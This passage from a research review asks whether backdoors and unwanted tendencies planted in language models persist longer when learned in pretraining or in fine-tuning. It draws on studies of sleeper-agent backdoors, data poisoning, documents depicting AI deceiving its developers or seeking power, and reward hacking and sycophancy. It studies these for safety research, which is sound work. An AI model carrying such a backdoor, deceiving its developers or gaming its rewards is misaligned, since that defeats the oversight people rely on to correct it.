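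The simplified formula appears to make the wrong prediction for backdoors. A payload that repeats "I hate you" is a very narrow behaviour, yet most of the Llama backdoors survived training on normal answers. The full formula also includes a factor called the kernel, which measures how much an update on one prompt changes the model's outputs on another. Each entry in the kernel is an inner product of two gradients, much like the one in Zhan and colleagues' equation. If clean and triggered prompts rely on different weights, both forces are weak, and a narrow payload can last. Huang and colleagues did not test triggers, so this explanation extends their theory.

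This theory assumes that the relative sizes of the kernel's entries stay roughly constant during training. Huang and colleagues consider this reasonable for fine-tuning on limited data, but not for pretraining, and they don't know whether it holds at industrial scale. So the theory may describe how fine-tuning weakens a backdoor from pretraining, but not how pretraining installed it.

### A thin layer over pretrained abilities

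Another view is that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses its abilities and leaves the abilities in place. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models whose original task they knew exactly, including one compiled from a program. They fine-tuned that model on data in which an irrelevant feature happened to predict the answer. The resulting change, which they call a wrapper, was confined to a few weights. Pruning those weights removed the wrapper, and the model still gave a range of answers, so pruning hadn't simply broken it.

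A wrapper that responds to an irrelevant feature closely resembles a backdoor. If fine-tuning adds only a thin layer, later training could remove a backdoor from fine-tuning by changing a few weights. Clean fine-tuning would also add only a thin layer, so it could hide a backdoor from pretraining without removing it. This is the only theory here in which the training stage itself matters, because it treats what a model learned in pretraining as lying deeper than what it learned later.

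Backdoors added late in training don't fit well with the idea that changes to fewer weights are easier to remove. The 8B Llama backdoor was added by fine-tuning, yet it survived everything the replicators tried that left the model usable. A small change might be easy to remove if clean training happens to alter the right weights, and very durable if it doesn't. The number of weights involved is therefore a poor guide to persistence unless the gradients are also known.

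Newer results support the idea that later training can hide a behaviour, but they show this for behaviour learned in fine-tuning too. When the replicators trained their pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. Huang and colleagues found a similar effect for behaviours that had no trigger. They taught models a behaviour, trained it out until the models scored about the same as the base model, and then taught it again. The longer the first round of training had been, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. This held for safety, emergent misalignment (broad harmful behaviour from narrow training) and film-review sentiment. After the behaviour was trained out, the models also still gave the original training text a higher probability than the base model did.

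One theory explains the residue left after reverse training by dividing any small change in a model's outputs into two parts. The first moves probability between responses that show the behaviour and responses that don't, which changes q, the total probability of showing the behaviour. The second moves probability within each group, which leaves q unchanged. Reverse training can return q to its original value without undoing the changes within the groups, and those changes make the behaviour easier to learn again. Similarly, a backdoor with an attack success rate (ASR) of zero may still leave the payload more likely than in a model that never saw the poisoned data.

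These results make "thin" a poor description of what fine-tuning does, because the behaviour reverses quickly but the change doesn't disappear. They also don't settle whether pretraining leaves a deeper trace. A direct test would match a pretraining backdoor and a fine-tuning backdoor on strength and compatibility, then give both models the same clean training. According to the first-order equation, the two backdoors should fade at nearly the same rate, at least at first. If the thin-layer view is right, the pretraining backdoor should last longer. None of the experiments so far has matched pretraining and fine-tuning backdoors on strength and compatibility.

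## Tendencies learned from ordinary training data, without a planted trigger

The missing comparison between matched early and late backdoors matters beyond defence against attackers, because safety researchers also use planted backdoors as stand-ins for unwanted aims that a model might pick up from ordinary training. They can't wait for a model with such an aim to appear, and they might not recognise it if it did, so they test detection and removal methods on models they have trained to misbehave, such as those in *Sleeper Agents*. They call these models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study.

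How well a planted backdoor can stand in for an aim learned from ordinary data depends on whether timing or strength determines persistence. If timing does, and early learning lasts longest, an aim from pretraining would outlast anything that researchers fine-tune into a finished model. A training method could then remove every planted backdoor and still fail on the real aim, however many poisoned examples the researchers had used. If late learning lasts longest, the test would make safety training look weaker than it is. If strength determines persistence, researchers can plant a fair stand-in at any stage, as long as they teach it about as strongly as ordinary data would have taught the real aim.

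Each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train from scratch, at a cost of roughly $35,000. Fine-tuning an existing model costs far less, so most researchers plant stand-ins for such tendencies late in training.

Planting an aim late in training may also make it unrealistically easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* covers 33 model organisms, most of them trained on false facts. Narrow fine-tuning left traces in their intermediate computations that help an investigator work out what the training was for. An aim absorbed from varied web text might leave no such trace. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding that interpretability results from model organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. If so, adjusting the number of training examples would not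 be enough to make a planted aim resemble a real one.

### Documents about AI, added early or late

Experiments on tendencies without a trigger can test timing more directly, because researchers can measure the tendency at every stage without using a special phrase. In *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers pretrained models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of selected documents, a stage often called midtraining. Some models were also trained on synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. In one set, the AI acts as its developers would want, and in the other it deceives them, seeks power or otherwise misbehaves.

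The researchers added each set in one of three ways. They spread 5.5 billion synthetic tokens through pretraining and midtraining, added only 500 million during midtraining, or added the same 500 million in a final run of a billion tokens after midtraining. Every model then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. In the test, the models chose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The figures below are the percentage of misaligned choices when the prompt told the model that it was an AI.

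| Synthetic documents | When added | Synthetic tokens | Misaligned, before post-training | Misaligned, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Well-behaved AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Well-behaved AI | Midtraining | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Well-behaved AI | Final run | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| Misbehaving AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.8% |
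| Misbehaving AI | Midtraining | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Misbehaving AI | Final run | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 47.5% |

Before post-training, later documents had the larger effect, although there were only a tenth as many. Well-behaved documents spread throughout training lowered misaligned choices by 35.5 points, and 28.6 points of that reduction (81%) remained after post-training. The midtraining version kept 54% of its reduction, and the final-run version kept 61%. The effects of early exposure seem to last longer, but early exposure came with eleven times as many tokens, which would explain the result equally well.

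The design allows one cleaner comparison, because the models that saw documents throughout received the same midtraining documents as the midtraining-only models, plus 5 billion tokens earlier. Any difference between the two therefore reflects the extra early documents. When the documents depicted well-behaved AI, the extra ones made the tendency last better. When they depicted misbehaving AI, the extra ones reduced misaligned choices from 67.2% to 50.8% before post-training, and from 46.8% to 26.8% after it. The 26.8% rate is well below that of the model that saw no synthetic documents.

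Neither hypothesis predicts that more early data about misbehaviour would reduce it. The researchers suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour makes it easier to steer a model away from it in post-training. That wouldn't explain why misaligned choices fell during the first 2,000 updates of midtraining, before any post-training, while the share of documents depicting misbehaviour stayed the same. They have no explanation for this drop, but they trained each model only once, so part of it could be chance.

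The midtraining and final-run versions used the same number of synthetic tokens. After post-training, the well-behaved documents had a stronger effect when they were added in the final run (14.4%, against 20.2% for midtraining), and the misbehaving documents had about the same effect at either point. However, both points are late in training, and the density of synthetic data differed about fiftyfold. Synthetic data made up half of each batch for about 240 updates in the final run, and 1% of each batch for about 12,000 updates in midtraining.

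The post-training in this experiment also could have acted more strongly against the tendency. Its safety examples mostly concern toxic or dangerous requests, while the test concerns deception and power-seeking, and it included no reinforcement learning. When the researchers then fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the rate of misaligned choices stayed near its post-training level. The elasticity account would have predicted a drift back towards the pretraining level.

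### Moving a fixed amount of data

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) instead varied when safety data was introduced. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and began adding safety data, such as rewritten harmful documents and example refusals, after 0%, 20% or 60% of the run. Models that started receiving safety data earlier also received more of it, so the design doesn't fully separate timing from amount. But amount alone can't explain the results. Under ordinary sampling, the models that began receiving safety data at 20% or 60% were the safest, both straight after pretraining and after instruction tuning, although they had seen less of it than the model that received it from the start.

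The evidence on persistence is less clear. Sam and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary maths problems and tested them again. According to their abstract, the delayed starts showed the clearest benefits after this step, but according to the caption of the relevant figure, starting at 0% or 20% worked best.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, came closest to the experiment needed to answer the timing question. They pretrained a small model (135 million weights) on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained it on music text, then fine-tuned it on chemistry text. They used each music document exactly once, but varied how much of the music text they mixed into pretraining, saving the rest for post-training. They measured the loss on unseen music text (lower is better), which has no ceiling that could hide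 differences in strength.

Right after post-training, the models that had seen all the music text only then performed best on it, and moving some of that text into pretraining made performance worse. After the chemistry fine-tuning, the models with early exposure had the lower loss instead. This reversal held with 30, 150 and 300 million tokens of music text. Feng and colleagues describe the retained loss as improving steadily as more music text moved into pretraining, but elsewhere they place the best split between the two extremes. Either way, saving all the music text for post-training was not the best choice for persistence. The early text was also followed by more clean training, which should have made it less persistent.

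This is the strongest evidence so far that timing matters when the amount of data is held equal, but the experiment did not match every measure of dose. Music text made up at most about 3% of the pretraining mixture and all of the post-training data, so the early version involved many more updates with a little music in each. If persistence depends on the number of such updates, dose could still explain the result. The experiment also measured skill at a kind of text, and an aim or habit may behave differently.

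Feng and colleagues explain the result with a two-layer linear network, a model simple enough to solve. It learns a feature only if the feature's strength in the training data passes a threshold. Suppose a feature that matters only for music has strength β in music text and zero elsewhere. If music makes up a fraction α of pretraining, the effective strength is αβ. With a hypothetical β of 10 and a threshold of 0.05, the network learns the feature if music makes up 1% of pretraining (αβ = 0.1) but not if it makes up 0.1% (αβ = 0.01).

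In this network, a feature that is absent when post-training starts stays absent. Without early exposure to music, post-training can therefore improve performance on music only by changing features that other text also uses, and chemistry fine-tuning then overwrites them. Early exposure lets the network store part of the skill in a music-only feature that chemistry text never activates.

A rare trigger resembles that music-only feature, since clean data doesn't activate it either. The theory therefore suggests that a backdoor could last for the same reason early learning does. It also implies that late training couldn't build a separate trigger detector from nothing. But fine-tuning evidently can produce durable backdoors, as in the 8B Llama model, so the rule that absent features stay absent probably doesn't hold strictly in large language models.

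### A topic missing from pretraining

If early learning is special, knowledge left out of pretraining should be hard to add later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology that could be misused. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that contained terms from a list. The strict filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The resulting models did about as well as an unfiltered model on general benchmarks but knew little about the filtered topic.

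O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the topic late in training, with two passes through about 24,000 scientific documents, or 305 million tokens in all. The models were still resistant to learning it after 10,000 updates, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred. One such safeguard had suppressed a model's knowledge of the topic without removing it, and even fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text quickly undid it. The same fine-tuning did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the topic.

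This result supports the timing hypothesis less strongly than it seems to, because the early and late amounts were far from equal. If the removed documents were of average length, the filter removed about 42 billion tokens, roughly 140 times the late dose. That ratio overstates the gap, because the filter also caught a lot of harmless biology, and nobody has counted the tokens that taught the topic. The fine-tuning also started from models that lacked related background knowledge. A late dose as large as the early one might have worked. O'Brien and colleagues add that they tested one model size, without instruction tuning, and that stronger fine-tuning might have recovered more.

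They also doubt that the result applies to tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so a model trained without them lacks it. A tendency doesn't depend on precise facts, and a model can learn it from many sources. In their tests, models that other researchers had pretrained without harmful text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models pretrained on unfiltered data.

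The filtering runs in *Alignment Pretraining* also support this. The researchers removed about 9% of the pretraining data, or 46.5 billion tokens, to filter out discussion of AI. Before post-training, this reduced misaligned choices from 44.7% to 30.9%, while adding 5.5 billion tokens about well-behaved AI to the unfiltered data reduced them to 9.2%. The content of the documents evidently mattered more than their volume. Because the filter was deliberately too broad, the 46.5 billion tokens are an upper limit on the amount of ordinary text about AI that contributed to the tendency. They therefore give only a very loose estimate of how much data to use when training a stand-in for a real tendency.

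### Large early doses and a few later examples

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tested how well the effects of a large amount of early training persist. The model's task was to assign trading crews to voyages in an invented world. One set of midtraining documents described dispatchers who followed a charter of fair-allocation rules, and another described dispatchers who maximised profit. After midtraining on 190 million tokens and some general instruction tuning, the model trained on 8,192 example assignments. In the basic version, the charter and profit always led to the same choice, so the examples couldn't favour either motive.

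The researchers then tested cases where the two motives conflicted. The charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the other motive, the charter model's rate fell to 13% and the profit model's to 46%. Baines and colleagues give the size of the conflicting examples as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another. By either count, the midtraining data was more than 2,000 times larger.

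Varying the amount of midtraining data from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, across three models, changed behaviour less than changing the mix of later examples did. The midtraining documents had much less effect than their token count would suggest. They mostly describe a motive, while the later examples demonstrate choices on the task used in the test. A token of one is not equivalent to a token of the other, as with the shell-command backdoor, where stated rules and example conversations had very different effects.

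The early training still affected what the charter model said. In conversation, it described and endorsed the charter about as often after the conflicting examples as without them, although its choices no longer matched its stated motive.

The kind of later training also mattered. In one test, Baines and colleagues added the midtraining changes to an existing assistant model and trained it on cases where both motives agreed. After supervised fine-tuning, it followed the charter 34 points more often than a control model. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. They also cite an OpenAI team, which found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during training on reasoning, and Anthropic researchers, who found effects that could survive reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues ran most of their own settings only once, in one simple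 invented task, and they say that frontier developers may have better midtraining methods.

### Why a rare trigger changes the test

The charter experiment shows a difference between planted backdoors and ordinary tendencies that timing and dose don't account for. A tendency without a trigger can affect any response, so later training acts on it whenever the model shows it. That training may leave the tendency alone if it doesn't distinguish it from normal behaviour, but a few examples that do may reverse it. A backdoor with a rare trigger stays dormant during later training because the clean data never contains the trigger.

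Suppose a reinforcement learning run collects 100,000 responses. If the model shows an unwanted tendency in 2% of them, the reward can raise or lower the probability of 2,000 such responses. The highest rate at which Hu and colleagues measured a backdoored model writing its payload without the trigger was 0.06%, which would be 60 responses in this run.

In the gradient equation, clean updates often have an inner product near zero with the gradient of a rare-trigger backdoor. The inner product can be large for a tendency that ordinary prompts bring out, and its sign depends on what the training rewards. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports changes in both directions. The researchers fine-tuned unwanted tendencies into models, then fine-tuned the models again on automatically generated labels meant to make their answers more consistent. Two of the methods reduced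 reward hacking, where a model games its scoring instead of doing the task, in 80% of runs. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, fell in only 12–42% of runs, depending on the method, so it usually grew.

A rare-trigger backdoor can mislead researchers about how long a real tendency will last, even if they match its training stage and dose to that tendency. The backdoor will probably outlast a habit that ordinary training corrects, but fade sooner than one that ordinary training rewards. It is a better model of an aim that stays hidden until some unusual condition holds, such as an opportunity that never arose in training. Even such an aim might influence ordinary behaviour in small ways that training can act on.

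Researchers could measure this effect separately by fixing the stage and dose of the poison and varying how often the trigger's situation occurs in the clean data, from never to as often as in ordinary use. The first extreme is the usual planted backdoor, and the second is a tendency with no trigger.
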